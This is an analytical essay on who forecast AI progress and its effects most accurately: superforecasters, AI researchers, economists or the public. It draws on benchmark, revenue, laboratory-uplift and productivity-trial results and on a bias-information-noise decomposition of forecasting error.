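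These shifts don't show that superforecasters had become more accurate. Their forecasts had started lower, so they had further to rise. On the one METR forecast with a close deadline, the groups hardly differed. For the end of 2026, the median superforecaster expected a best result of 3.5 hours, the median expert 3.4 and the median member of the public 3. The best result was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview version of Anthropic's Mythos model.

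A simple extrapolation would have given higher numbers than both groups' medians, which therefore implied that progress would slow down. In LEAP's first survey, a panelist estimated that METR's time horizons were growing four- to tenfold a year, and Murphy and colleagues thought the true rate was probably in that range. Starting from 1.5 hours in April 2026, fourfold yearly growth gives about 4 hours by the end of the year and 8 hours by the summer of 2027. Tenfold growth gives about 7.5 hours by the end of the year and 8 hours in January 2027. Todd had forecast 6 hours for the end of 2026, and in October he considered that forecast on track.

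Superforecasters also expected faster progress than experts did in AI's forecasting ability. An earlier LEAP survey, published in February 2026, asked when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark for comparing AI systems with human forecasters. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. By July 2026, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, AI had probably matched the superforecasters, and one system ranked above them even on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting websites.

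All three medians now look late, but the superforecasters' was the closest. Superforecasters were arguably the domain experts on this question, because they know how much of their work is looking up data and finding base rates, while a machine-learning researcher may never have made a scored forecast.

### AI researchers and close followers of AI

LEAP's experts are a selected group, and surveys of AI researchers reach far more people. The first large survey, in 2016, asked 352 researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared their answers with events about six years later and found that on the whole they had been "just right". Respondents to the 2022 survey, which went out a few months before ChatGPT appeared, did worse. They thought it would be years before AI could write a high-school history essay, but it could do so within months.

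In December 2024 AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Todd reports that their median date for AI solving a major open mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. AI seems to have done it in 2026. Less than a year after the survey, LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance by 2040, which implies a date in the 2030s. Part of this difference comes from the wording, since LEAP's question also counted substantial assistance from AI. But LEAP's experts had also seen more recent news, including the Olympiad gold medals of July 2025 and Demis Hassabis's statement that his company was close to solving one of the problems.

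Around the time of the researchers' survey, readers of the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, did much better than the researchers on a different kind of question. The site asked them to forecast the best scores on five benchmarks at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analyzed the 421 responses with the survey's organizers.

| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
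|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is the level of a human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55%, or 71.7% with o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, or 24% with o3 | 40% | 40.7% |

The medians were almost exact on RE-Bench and FrontierMath. On OSWorld the respondents anticipated about three-quarters of the rise, and on Cybench a little over half. They were too optimistic only on SWE-bench Verified. (OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so that comparison is rough.)

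The respondents also judged their own uncertainty well. Between a third and two-fifths of them gave optional ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. On average, 81% of these ranges contained it (87%, 87%, 70%, 86% and 77% on the five benchmarks). They were much better calibrated than the British experts' forecasts of COVID-19 deaths. However, people who chose to give a range may have been more careful than the rest.

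### Which kind of expertise helped

Nearly three-quarters of the AI Digest's respondents said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, but they were not senior scientists, and only about 15% of all respondents had more than five years' experience. The organizers had recruited them mainly through posts on X and a monthly newsletter. The respondents followed AI news closely, and half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

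That view doesn't explain their accuracy. Epoch AI found that respondents who expected such machines after 2030 scored slightly better than those who expected them by 2030, though the difference was not statistically significant. People convinced that AI would soon transform the world gave higher benchmark forecasts, but these were no closer to the results. In May 2025, an Epoch AI analyst incorrectly expected FrontierMath scores to be clearly above 50% by the end of the year.

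Professional specialty doesn't seem to matter much either. Murphy and colleagues compared LEAP's computer scientists, economists, industry employees and policy specialists with one another, and only 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference. About 20 would be expected by chance. If training models for a living gave people a distinctive view of the next few years, the computer scientists and industry employees should differ from the economists, but their median forecasts are nearly the same. Individual computer scientists and industry employees may still turn out to be more accurate.

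Knowing the latest scores and how fast they have been rising may better explain who forecast well. Among the respondents who explained their Cybench forecasts, the less successful often argued that the tasks were hard instead of extrapolating the trend in scores. The effect of recent information is clearer on FrontierMath. OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, while the survey was open, and the model raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. Epoch AI found that the median forecast was around 30% too low before the announcement and around 10% too high after it. Respondents who answered a few weeks later therefore had a large advantage, and the XPT's experts may have benefited similarly from hearing about Minerva.

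The AI Digest's readers may have done so much better than the 1,000 researchers because the two groups answered different kinds of questions. The readers forecast scores one year ahead on tests with a visible trend, while the researchers had to predict the year of an achievement with no trend to extrapolate. If they had exchanged questions, the researchers might have done well on FrontierMath, and the readers might have been wrong by decades on the mathematics problem. The dates of the surveys can't explain the difference, since both groups answered at about the same time.

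A short horizon helps, but not reliably. LEAP's experts also had only about a year to forecast on LiveCodeBench Pro and could see the current best score, yet the best score passed their median forecast within weeks. The AI Digest's respondents might not repeat their success either. The best FrontierMath score rose by roughly 20 points between o3's announcement and the end of 2025, then by more than 50 in the first nine months of 2026. Someone who had forecast 2025 perfectly and expected the same gain in 2026 would have been about 30 points too low by September.

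The AI Digest survey had no separate panel of superforecasters, so it can't show whether generalists would have done as well with the same information. The leaderboard is only weak evidence on this question. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who specializes in forecasting AI, came third of the 421 participants, and Peter Wildeford, who regularly ranks near the top of general forecasting contests, came fourteenth.

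## Who forecast AI's effects in the world better

Experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on benchmarks, but forecasts of AI's effects have been too high in some cases and too low in others. Forecasters expected AI to help beginners in a laboratory much more than it did, and they expected AI companies to earn about half as much as they did. Questions about effects also call for different experts, such as virologists and economists instead of machine-learning researchers.

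### Virology on a test and in the laboratory

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong records in geopolitical tournaments. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory research. The survey included questions about both practical work and the Virology Capabilities Test, which is about troubleshooting experiments. Most participants expected that AI would not outperform the best of five teams of virologists on this test until after 2030. By April 2025, within months of the survey, the institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio had found that OpenAI's o3 model matched top virologists on the test.

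Both groups' forecasts were at least five years too late, so it hardly matters which was slightly closer. Virologists can judge how hard the test is, but the answer also depended on how fast language models were improving, which is outside their field. The survey had no separate group of machine-learning researchers. Their forecasts might have been better, though they too have underestimated progress on most tests.

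In the second study, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts to predict the result of a randomized trial by the nonprofit Active Site. The trial gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three basic laboratory tasks with little instruction. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the language models of mid-2025, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. The table shows the median forecasts of the share of novices who would complete all three tasks.

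| Forecasters | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| Both expert groups together | 20% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The novices with AI did no better than the others. The superforecasters came closest to predicting this, the virologists were furthest off, and the biosecurity experts' medians were in between.

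The virologists' error came mostly from overestimating how many novices would succeed without AI. Both groups expected AI to raise the success rate by about the same amount, 10 percentage points going by the virologists' medians and 8 going by the superforecasters'. The superforecasters were nearly right about the success rate without AI but still expected AI to double it.

The trial's result is imprecise. If the two groups had 76 and 77 members, the percentages correspond to five successes without AI and four with it. The 95% confidence interval for four successes among 77 people extends up to a true rate of about 13%. AI may therefore have helped somewhat, but the superforecasters' 16% was still too high and the experts' 40% was far too high.

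The ranking in the table is uncertain because none of the differences between groups was statistically significant. The closest to significance was the gap between the virologists' 40% and the 20% median of everyone else, with a p-value of 0.065. When Parry and colleagues repeatedly redrew the sample at random, the three groups kept the same order in more than 75% of the draws. They also scored each respondent on 12 questions with known answers. The 15 most accurate were 10 superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists, while a random draw of 15 would contain about six, six and three.

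AI's effect on novices also depends on whether the work is hands-on. According to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), language models can enable people with limited training in biology to perform at or above expert level on computer-based tasks. A forecaster who relied on test scores would have overestimated how much AI helps novices in the laboratory, while relying on the laboratory trial would lead a forecaster to underestimate how much it helps them at a computer.

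After learning the result, the forecasters expected little change if Active Site repeated the trial with newer models. Their median forecast for the AI group was 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. These forecasts may prove too low, since the same kinds of forecasters have repeatedly underestimated how fast models improve.

### Experienced programmers

Many AI researchers program for a living, but in one trial machine-learning experts predicted AI's effect on programming speed about as poorly as economists did. In early 2025 METR ran a randomized trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who completed 246 real tasks in projects they knew well. METR chose at random which tasks they could use AI tools on. Economists predicted that AI would cut the time per task by 39%, machine-learning experts predicted 38%, and the developers themselves predicted 24%. The tasks took 19% longer with AI.

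The two kinds of expert made almost exactly the same error, so neither knowledge of the models nor knowledge of productivity research helped. Because METR did not ask superforecasters, the trial can't show whether generalists would have done better. It also covered only a small group of developers, who already knew their own projects well.

The slowdown probably did not last. METR (2026) tried to measure the effect again with newer tools and reported in February that its data were unreliable. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, which would make the measured benefit too small if they are the ones who benefit most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who took part, and it could not properly measure the working time of people who ran several AI agents at once. Based on conversations with participants, METR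 thinks AI was likely speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier.

In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent said that AI had tripled the speed of their work, while median estimates of the increase in its value ranged from 1.4-fold to twofold. Respondents estimated a 1.3-fold increase in value for March 2025 and a twofold increase for March 2026, and they forecast a 2.5-fold increase for March 2027. These self-reports may be unreliable, because developers in the 2025 trial believed afterwards that AI had reduced the time they took by 20%, when it had increased it by 19%.

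The experts' forecast of a speed-up may therefore have been more premature than mistaken, but it was still badly wrong for the tools and developers in the trial.

### Revenue and working hours

Forecasts of AI companies' revenue have been too low. The AI Digest survey, whose respondents predicted several 2025 benchmark scores well, also included questions about AI's effects:

| Question for the end of 2025 | Value at the start | Median forecast | Result |
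|---|---|---|---|
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 0.38% to 0.45% | 2% | about 0.625% |
| OpenAI raises its cybersecurity risk level | Low | 60% for a rise to medium | Yes |
| OpenAI raises its risk level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Medium | 30% for a rise to high | Yes |
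| OpenAI raises its risk level for model autonomy | Low | 65% for a rise to medium | Yes |
| OpenAI raises its risk level for persuasion | Medium | 40% for a rise to high | No result, because OpenAI dropped the category |

Part of the error on revenue came from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of that year, OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached about $6.4 billion, according to Epoch AI. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the later figure. The outdated figure explains roughly two-fifths of the error. The rest came from underestimating growth. Revenue rose about 4.8-fold, while many of the respondents who explained their forecasts expected it to double or triple.

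The respondents also judged their own uncertainty less well on revenue than on benchmarks. Only 58% of their 80% ranges for revenue contained the result, compared with 81% on the benchmark questions.

Revenue forecasts for 2026 were also too low. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion of annualized revenue by the end of the year, but they had already reached $100 billion by July. Even the *AI 2027* scenario projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Todd's own median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies at the end of 2026 may be too high.

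Revenue is a useful measure of AI's effects because it is hard to manipulate. Todd calls it his favorite benchmark for this reason in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, arguing that companies that pay more for AI are probably getting something more useful. However, revenue doesn't measure how much AI changes a typical employee's work.

LEAP asked what share of US working hours generative AI would assist. The actual figure comes from a quarterly survey in which the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming ask workers how much they use AI, according to the FRED Blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The median expert forecast 4% for 2025, 8% for 2027 and 18% for 2030, according to *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?*, a prediction-market page that quotes LEAP's results. Superforecasters gave similar answers. Todd puts the actual share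 at the end of 2025 at 5.7%.

The share had been about 4.1% in November 2024, so a forecast of 4% for 2025 implied no growth, but the share grew by nearly 40% in about a year. If that rate continued, it would reach about 11% by the end of 2027, well above the experts' 8% and close to Todd's forecast of 12%. Neither group had an advantage on this question, and extending the trend would have been more accurate than either group's forecast.

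### Public concern and OpenAI's risk levels

The AI Digest's respondents overestimated how much public concern would grow. They expected the share of Americans who consider technology the country's main problem to reach 2%, but it rose only from about 0.4% to 0.6%. Some respondents forecast more than 5% because they thought job losses and fears about AI safety would alarm the public. Three-quarters of the respondents themselves gave more than a 10% chance that machines better than human workers at every task would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction, and they may have assumed that others would soon share their concern.

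The median forecasts of OpenAI's risk levels scored slightly worse than always answering 50%, with an average Brier score of 0.26 across the three increases that happened. The median respondent gave more than 50% to two of them but only 30% to the one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, which accounted for most of the error. Epoch AI found that many respondents doubted that models could give meaningful help to people with only basic training, which was one way to meet OpenAI's threshold.

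That can be reconciled with Active Site's trial, in which forecasters overestimated how much AI would help novices, because the two outcomes measure different things. OpenAI's risk level is the company's judgment of what a model might enable, and Epoch AI thinks GPT-5.2, released months after the trial's models, met the threshold. The trial counted how many novices completed practical tasks within eight weeks. A forecaster could reasonably have predicted both a higher risk level and a disappointing trial.

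Questions like these also require knowledge of OpenAI. Some respondents thought the company would have a reason to underreport dangerous abilities, and it removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025, before anyone could score the question about it. Expertise in biology or machine learning helps little in predicting such decisions.

### AI that speeds up AI research

AI researchers should know more about AI's effect on their own work than about its other effects. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight AI experts and ten superforecasters whether AI progress would become three times as fast. Specifically, they asked whether "effective compute" would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute combines computing power with improvements in methods. If a new model uses twice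 the computing power of an old one, and its methods need only half as much power for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold.

The median expert gave a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. When both groups assumed that AI would beat human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects, they nearly agreed, with the experts at 20.5% and the superforecasters at 18%.

The two groups disagreed far more about the effects of the acceleration. The survey asked about four extreme events, including a halving or doubling of the world's energy consumption in one year and a higher risk of disasters on the scale of COVID-19. The experts' median was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The experts gave at least 36 times as much probability to these effects, but only two and a half times as much to the acceleration. A gap remained even when the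 forecasts assumed a tenfold acceleration. The medians are fragile because there were so few participants, and some of their forecasts differed by several orders of magnitude. The experts were also unusual, since all eight had some experience forecasting AI trends and only one had a doctorate in computer science.

The first outside measurement of an acceleration came in November 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes an 11-week investigation in which METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 times if models from other companies are included. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026),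 Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate.

This doesn't settle the 2025 question, which requires progress over two years to average three times its 2018 to 2024 pace. If progress in 2027 were twice as fast as in that period, progress in 2028 would have to be four times as fast. METR also compared Anthropic's latest year with the year before, which may already have been faster than the 2018 to 2024 average. Still, the finding makes the superforecasters' 8% look too low, and probably the experts' 20% as well.

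Even people known for expecting fast progress were surprised. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from METR's figures that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026, in the most aggressive of their model-based forecasts. He had also given a 50% chance that AI able to replace all of a company's human AI researchers would exist before 2029, and the whole group now expects it in 2027. That is a large change to base mainly on one partly redacted report. If the true speed-up is nearer the bottom of METR's range, their earlier forecasts were much less wrong.

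Forecasts of faster research can also refer to quite different quantities. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster researchers must be working if AI has doubled the pace of progress. (Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation.) Progress comes from more computing power and from better methods, and AI mainly speeds up the second. Better methods would therefore have to arrive about two to three times as fast. Finding them takes both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace of discovery is proportional to the square root of their product:

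pace of discovery ∝ √(labor × experimental computing power)

Making progress two to three times as fast with the same computing power takes between 2² = 4 and 3² = 9 times as much labor. Cotra raises this to about ten times because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. She calls the figure very uncertain, but it is close to the roughly twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff informally report. By the same formula, researchers who work three times as fast would find better methods only 1.7 times as fast, so predicting a threefold gain in productivity is very different from predicting threefold progress.

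### Economists on growth and jobs

Economists are the natural experts on how AI will affect growth and employment. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, researchers surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The groups largely agreed about the technology. Economists gave a 61% chance, AI experts 62%, superforecasters 55% and the public 59% that AI progress by 2030 would be at least moderate, which in the survey meant AI that can complete five-day coding tasks and run research laboratories semi-autonomously.

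Economists, AI experts and superforecasters also agreed about growth. The median respondent in every group expected the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year, compared with typical official and private forecasts of 1.7% to 2%, according to the working paper, also called *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Individual experts disagreed mainly about the economic effects of powerful AI, and much less about how fast it will arrive.

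The economists gave reasons for expecting modest effects. Electrification and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, and power plants and data centers take years to build. An aging population and trade conflicts could offset some of the gains. If AI progress is rapid, with AI running businesses as well as a competent chief executive and robots doing nearly all household and industrial tasks, the median economist expected growth of 3.5% a year by 2050. The median economist also expected labor force participation in that case to fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 55% in 2050, with AI causing about half of the drop. The economists were very unsure about this scenario, and their 80% ranges for growth ran from 1% to 7%.

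None of these forecasts has resolved. The early evidence supports the cautious view. Todd notes that most forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by late 2026, and there had been none. But it is easy to predict that a large economy will continue roughly as before for a year or two, so being right about that is weak evidence of who will be right about 2030.

LEAP's panelists have forecast more specific economic outcomes. In LEAP's fourth survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about the worldwide capacity of very large data centers, which was 36 gigawatts in 2024. For the end of 2030, the median expert forecast 92 gigawatts, the median superforecaster 86 and the median member of the public 83. The groups also gave similar dates for when three companies with at most five employees would each be worth $10 billion: 2031 for the public, 2032 for experts and 2033 for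 superforecasters. Superforecasters expected 10% of large technology companies' new hires in 2040 to have a year's experience or less, while experts expected 7.8%.

### When AI researchers do worse

There is little evidence that AI researchers are worse than generalists at forecasting AI's effects. Machine-learning experts made a large error in the programmer trial, but that trial included no generalists for comparison. Generalists outperformed experts in the laboratory trial, but those experts were virologists and biosecurity specialists. LEAP's question about working hours comes closest to a direct test. On that question, the experts, only some of whom were AI researchers, did about as well as the superforecasters.

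AI researchers' forecasts are probably least reliable when a model's output is only one step in someone else's work. In both trials, forecasters expected too much from tools that had done well on tests. The results also depended on novices' manual skill in one trial and on how well programmers already knew their projects in the other. Researchers who have watched test scores rise may underestimate these limits.

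Discounting expert optimism in general would be a mistake. The revenue forecasts were already too low by almost half, so a discount would have made them worse.

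## Why the two groups err differently

Forecasters can be inaccurate for different reasons. One may give too high a probability on every question, another may lack facts that others have, and a third may have the facts but turn them into erratic probabilities. Averaging several people's forecasts does a lot to reduce erratic errors but much less to reduce a bias they all share. The best way to combine experts with generalists therefore depends on which kind of error each group makes.

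### Bias, information and noise

*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov, Tetlock and Mellers, 2021) splits forecasting error into three parts. Bias is a systematic tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low. Information is how much of the relevant evidence a forecaster uses. Noise is variation in the forecasts that is unrelated to the outcome.

In their example game, someone tosses a fair coin twice and forecasters give the probability of two heads. The Brier scores in the last column follow from the forecasts.

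| Forecaster | Forecast | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Has seen neither toss | Always 25% | 0.188 |
| Has seen the first toss (information) | 0% after tails, 50% after heads | 0.125 |
| Has seen neither toss and thinks heads comes up 60% of the time (bias) | Always 36% | 0.200 |
| Has seen an unrelated toss and mistakes it for the first one (noise) | 0% after tails, 50% after heads | 0.250 |

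The informed forecaster and the noisy one give the same mix of forecasts, both averaging 25%, so we can tell that one of them knows something only by checking the forecasts against the outcomes. The noisy forecaster would have done better to ignore the toss.

The model applies the same idea to real events. It adds up all the evidence for and against an event, including evidence that does not exist yet, into a total Z*, and the event happens if Z* is above zero. The forecaster has only an impression of that total, Z. The three parts are then:

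bias = mean of Z − mean of Z*

information = covariance of Z and Z*

noise = variance of Z − covariance of Z and Z*

Z* has a variance of 1, so information runs from 0 (none) to 1 (omniscience). The forecaster's stated probability is Φ(Z / √(1 − information)), where Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

Satopää and colleagues estimate the three parts from many people's forecasts on many events with known outcomes, because nobody can measure them from a single forecast. Broadly, bias appears as a gap between the average forecast and the share of events that occur, and information appears as higher forecasts for events that occur than for those that don't. The remaining variation is noise. In simulations with 100 questions, the typical error of the estimates was always below 0.14 and mostly below 0.05.

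The method assumes that forecasters are unaware of their own bias and noise, because otherwise they would correct for them. It also assumes that the questions are independent, an assumption that matters a great deal for AI.

### Why superforecasters beat other amateurs

The researchers applied the model to the intelligence tournament of 2011 to 2015. They used yes-or-no questions that were open for at most 180 days, and took each person's forecast from 30 days before the answer was known. They reworded the questions so that "yes" always meant a change from the status quo. On 140 questions, they compared superforecasters with participants who had worked alone and without training.

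| | Untrained individuals | Superforecasters | Resulting cut in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0.36 | −0.09 | 15.0% |
| Information | 0.32 | 0.60 | 8.1% |
| Noise | 1.02 | 0.28 | 23.5% |

Lower noise accounts for half of the superforecasters' advantage, lower bias for about a third, and better information for about a sixth. The researchers averaged the results over all six orders in which the three could change, because the value of removing one kind of error depends on how much of the others remains. Superforecasters' lead over ordinary trained teams divides in nearly the same proportions.

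The result for bias is the least certain. The model gives a 90% probability that the superforecasters were less biased than the untrained participants, and close to 100% that they had less noise and more information. Under the model's formula, the estimates imply that untrained participants gave an average forecast of about 37% and superforecasters about 21%, for changes that happened about 20% of the time.

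The percentages in the table add up to 47%, but the actual scores fell by nearly 60%, from 0.19 to 0.08. The model splits up the improvement it predicts, which can differ from the observed improvement. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), which applies the same method to language models, reports a smaller mismatch of one or two percentage points.

In this model, "noise" includes overconfidence as well as carelessness, so someone who says 95% when 80% is justified counts as noisy. It may also include systematic errors that the model leaves out. Superforecasters' low noise is partly a result of selection, since people with erratic forecasts could not have reached the top 2%. Still, the finding changes the usual picture of superforecasters as people who notice clues that others miss. Even the project's training, which its designers meant to correct biases, helped individuals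 almost entirely by making their forecasts less noisy.

Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise. A panel's average therefore already has much of the benefit that a single superforecaster offers over a single amateur. When the median of 60 superforecasters differs from the median of 300 experts, the gap probably has more to do with bias and information than noise.

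### What AI experts know and what may mislead them

The tournament study compared superforecasters with other amateurs, not with experts, and its questions were mostly geopolitical. Splitting the errors of AI experts and superforecasters in the same way would take dozens of resolved AI questions, but the XPT had four. The independence assumption would also fail, because the answers to AI questions tend to move together, whereas forecasts on two different events in the tournament had an average correlation of only 0.12. A single surprise could then show up in the model as a lasting bias. The claims about AI that follow are therefore largely conjecture, though some have indirect support.

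Experts plausibly have more information than generalists. Employees of an AI company may know which models it plans to release and which tests it is optimizing for, and researchers know how fast scores tend to rise once they start rising. The AI Digest survey's forecasts for FrontierMath improved after OpenAI announced o3, but the announcement was public, so generalists could learn of it as easily as experts.

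Reasoning about what AI companies want was less useful. Epoch AI read explanations from some of the survey's respondents, most of whom had some experience in AI. On SWE-bench Verified, some argued that scores would rise quickly because companies optimize their models for it, and the median forecast was too high. On the machine-learning test RE-Bench, people who made the same argument tended to forecast 1.2 or more, which was also too high. On the hacking test Cybench, many thought companies would avoid reporting high scores for fear of scrutiny, and the median forecast was much too low.

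Epoch AI considers the arguments about SWE-bench Verified broadly correct and finds it slightly puzzling that the score did not end up nearer 90%. The difficulty may be that a forecaster can know a company's incentives without knowing how many points they will add to the score. Some respondents also missed information that anyone could have looked up and forecast a RE-Bench score above 1.82, which Epoch AI estimates to be the maximum possible.

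Experts' forecasts of AI progress could be biased in either direction. People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to enter the field, and people whose salaries or grants depend on progress have a reason to believe in it. Both would make forecasts too high. Daily experience of failed training runs and unsolved technical problems could make them too low.

There is little evidence that career interest is a major cause. Industry employees have more to gain from optimism about AI than economists do, yet the two groups' median forecasts in LEAP were nearly the same. Experts' benchmark forecasts were also mostly too low, so other factors must have outweighed any optimism from self-selection or self-interest. The AI researchers' median date of about 2054 for solving a major open mathematics problem could reflect attention to obstacles, or simply a lack of information, since most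 researchers do not work at the few companies that build the strongest models.

Detailed knowledge may also make people slow to change their minds. In Asterisk's *How Not To Predict The Future*, an analyst at the Forecasting Research Institute argues that experts find it harder to recognize when events have undermined their detailed models of the world, and that this danger grows with the time horizon. Many superforecasters with a specialty reportedly agree. This is testimony from people who value generalist methods rather than a test of the claim. The essay also warns of the opposite error, rethinking everything at each headline.

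### Base rates and exponential growth

Superforecasters' low noise should carry over to AI questions because it comes from habits such as careful use of numbers, though this is also untested. Their handling of bias may not carry over. In the tournament, the status quo held about four times out of five and most groups overestimated change, so forecasters who expected less change did better. On AI benchmarks, leaning toward the status quo makes forecasts worse.

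The XPT results fit this explanation. Superforecasters expected slower progress than the relevant experts did in both climate technology and AI, but were more accurate than the experts only on climate technology. A base rate taken from technologies that improve slowly would produce this pattern. However, the comparison covers only two fields, and the superforecasters may have known less about AI.

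Exponential growth makes the mistake larger. Suppose that a benchmark score rises from 2% to 4% in one period. A straight line predicts 6% for the next period, while a score that doubles reaches 8%. The gap is only two points, small enough to pass for chance. It soon becomes enormous:

| Period | Straight line | Score doubles | Odds double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 4% | 4% | 4% |
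| 2 | 6% | 8% | 8% |
| 3 | 8% | 16% | 14% |
| 4 | 10% | 32% | 25% |
| 5 | 12% | 64% | 40% |
| 6 | 14% | Impossible | 57% |
| 7 | 16% | Impossible | 72% |

A percentage can't keep doubling, so the last column is more realistic. It doubles the ratio of correct to incorrect answers each period, which gives an S-shaped curve. The curve looks exponential at first, is steepest around 50% and flattens near the top. Some of the respondents who overestimated SWE-bench Verified had cited the steep part of this curve, but the best score was already 72%, where the curve begins to flatten. Quantities with no upper limit, such as revenue or the length of the tasks that AI can complete, can double for much longer.

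Todd gives this as one reason his forecasts were too low. He had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%, not one from 10% to 12%.

His other reason was uncertainty about which trend to continue. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could be sure the faster pace would last. His forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one, but progress followed the new one. Forecasting a midpoint was reasonable, because unusual bursts often fade. A careful generalist would do the same, so forecasts that are too low don't prove that a forecaster misunderstood exponential growth. Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his later forecasts were more accurate.

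### Would a trend line have done better?

If people underestimate steady growth, a formula that continues it might be more accurate than their forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the XPT's participants with two simple formulas on the questions that had resolved. One assumed no change, and the other extended the current trend. Individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat either formula. The median of all their forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change formula and none that it beat the trend formula.

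The formulas did well partly because many of the questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. For a rare event, "no change" means a forecast of 0%, which gets a perfect score whenever the event doesn't happen. A person who gives a reasonable forecast of 3% scores slightly worse unless it does. The comparison pooled all subjects, so it doesn't show how either formula did on questions about AI. "No change" would clearly have been a terrible forecast for the mathematics benchmarks.

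On AI questions with a measured trend, such as the share of working hours that AI assists, extending the trend would often have been more accurate than either group's median forecast. On revenue, the usual extrapolation would have improved the forecasts but still been too low. Epoch AI calculates that tripling the correct starting figure would have given $19.2 billion for the end of 2025, when the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

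A trend line also requires judgment about where it starts and what shape it has. FrontierMath is a good example, because o3 raised the best score so suddenly. Extending the rise between late 2024 and the end of 2025, when the best score was 40.7%, gives four quite different forecasts for September 2026:

| Starting point in late 2024 | Straight line | Steady growth in the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2%, before o3 | 70% | 91% |
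| 24%, after o3 | 53% | 55% |

The actual score was 94%. All four forecasts are too low, and the choice of starting point, a matter of weeks, makes more difference than the choice of curve. Yet even the slowest of these trends would reach 75% by early 2028, while LEAP's median expert expected that score at the end of 2030. (The panel answered in the summer of 2025, without the year-end result.)

Simple trend extrapolation is hard to beat on AI questions, and a median forecast well below the trend is justified only if there is a specific reason to expect a slowdown. But extrapolation can't anticipate an acceleration, and it is no use for a first-time event such as the solution of a Millennium Prize Problem.

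### Technology questions on prediction markets

A much larger body of forecasts shows a bias in the other direction. In *The knowability of the future* (*PNAS*, October 2026), Dickerson, Shinitzky and colleagues analyzed about one million resolved questions from Metaculus and the prediction markets Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold. The questions cover twelve subject areas and horizons from hours to years.

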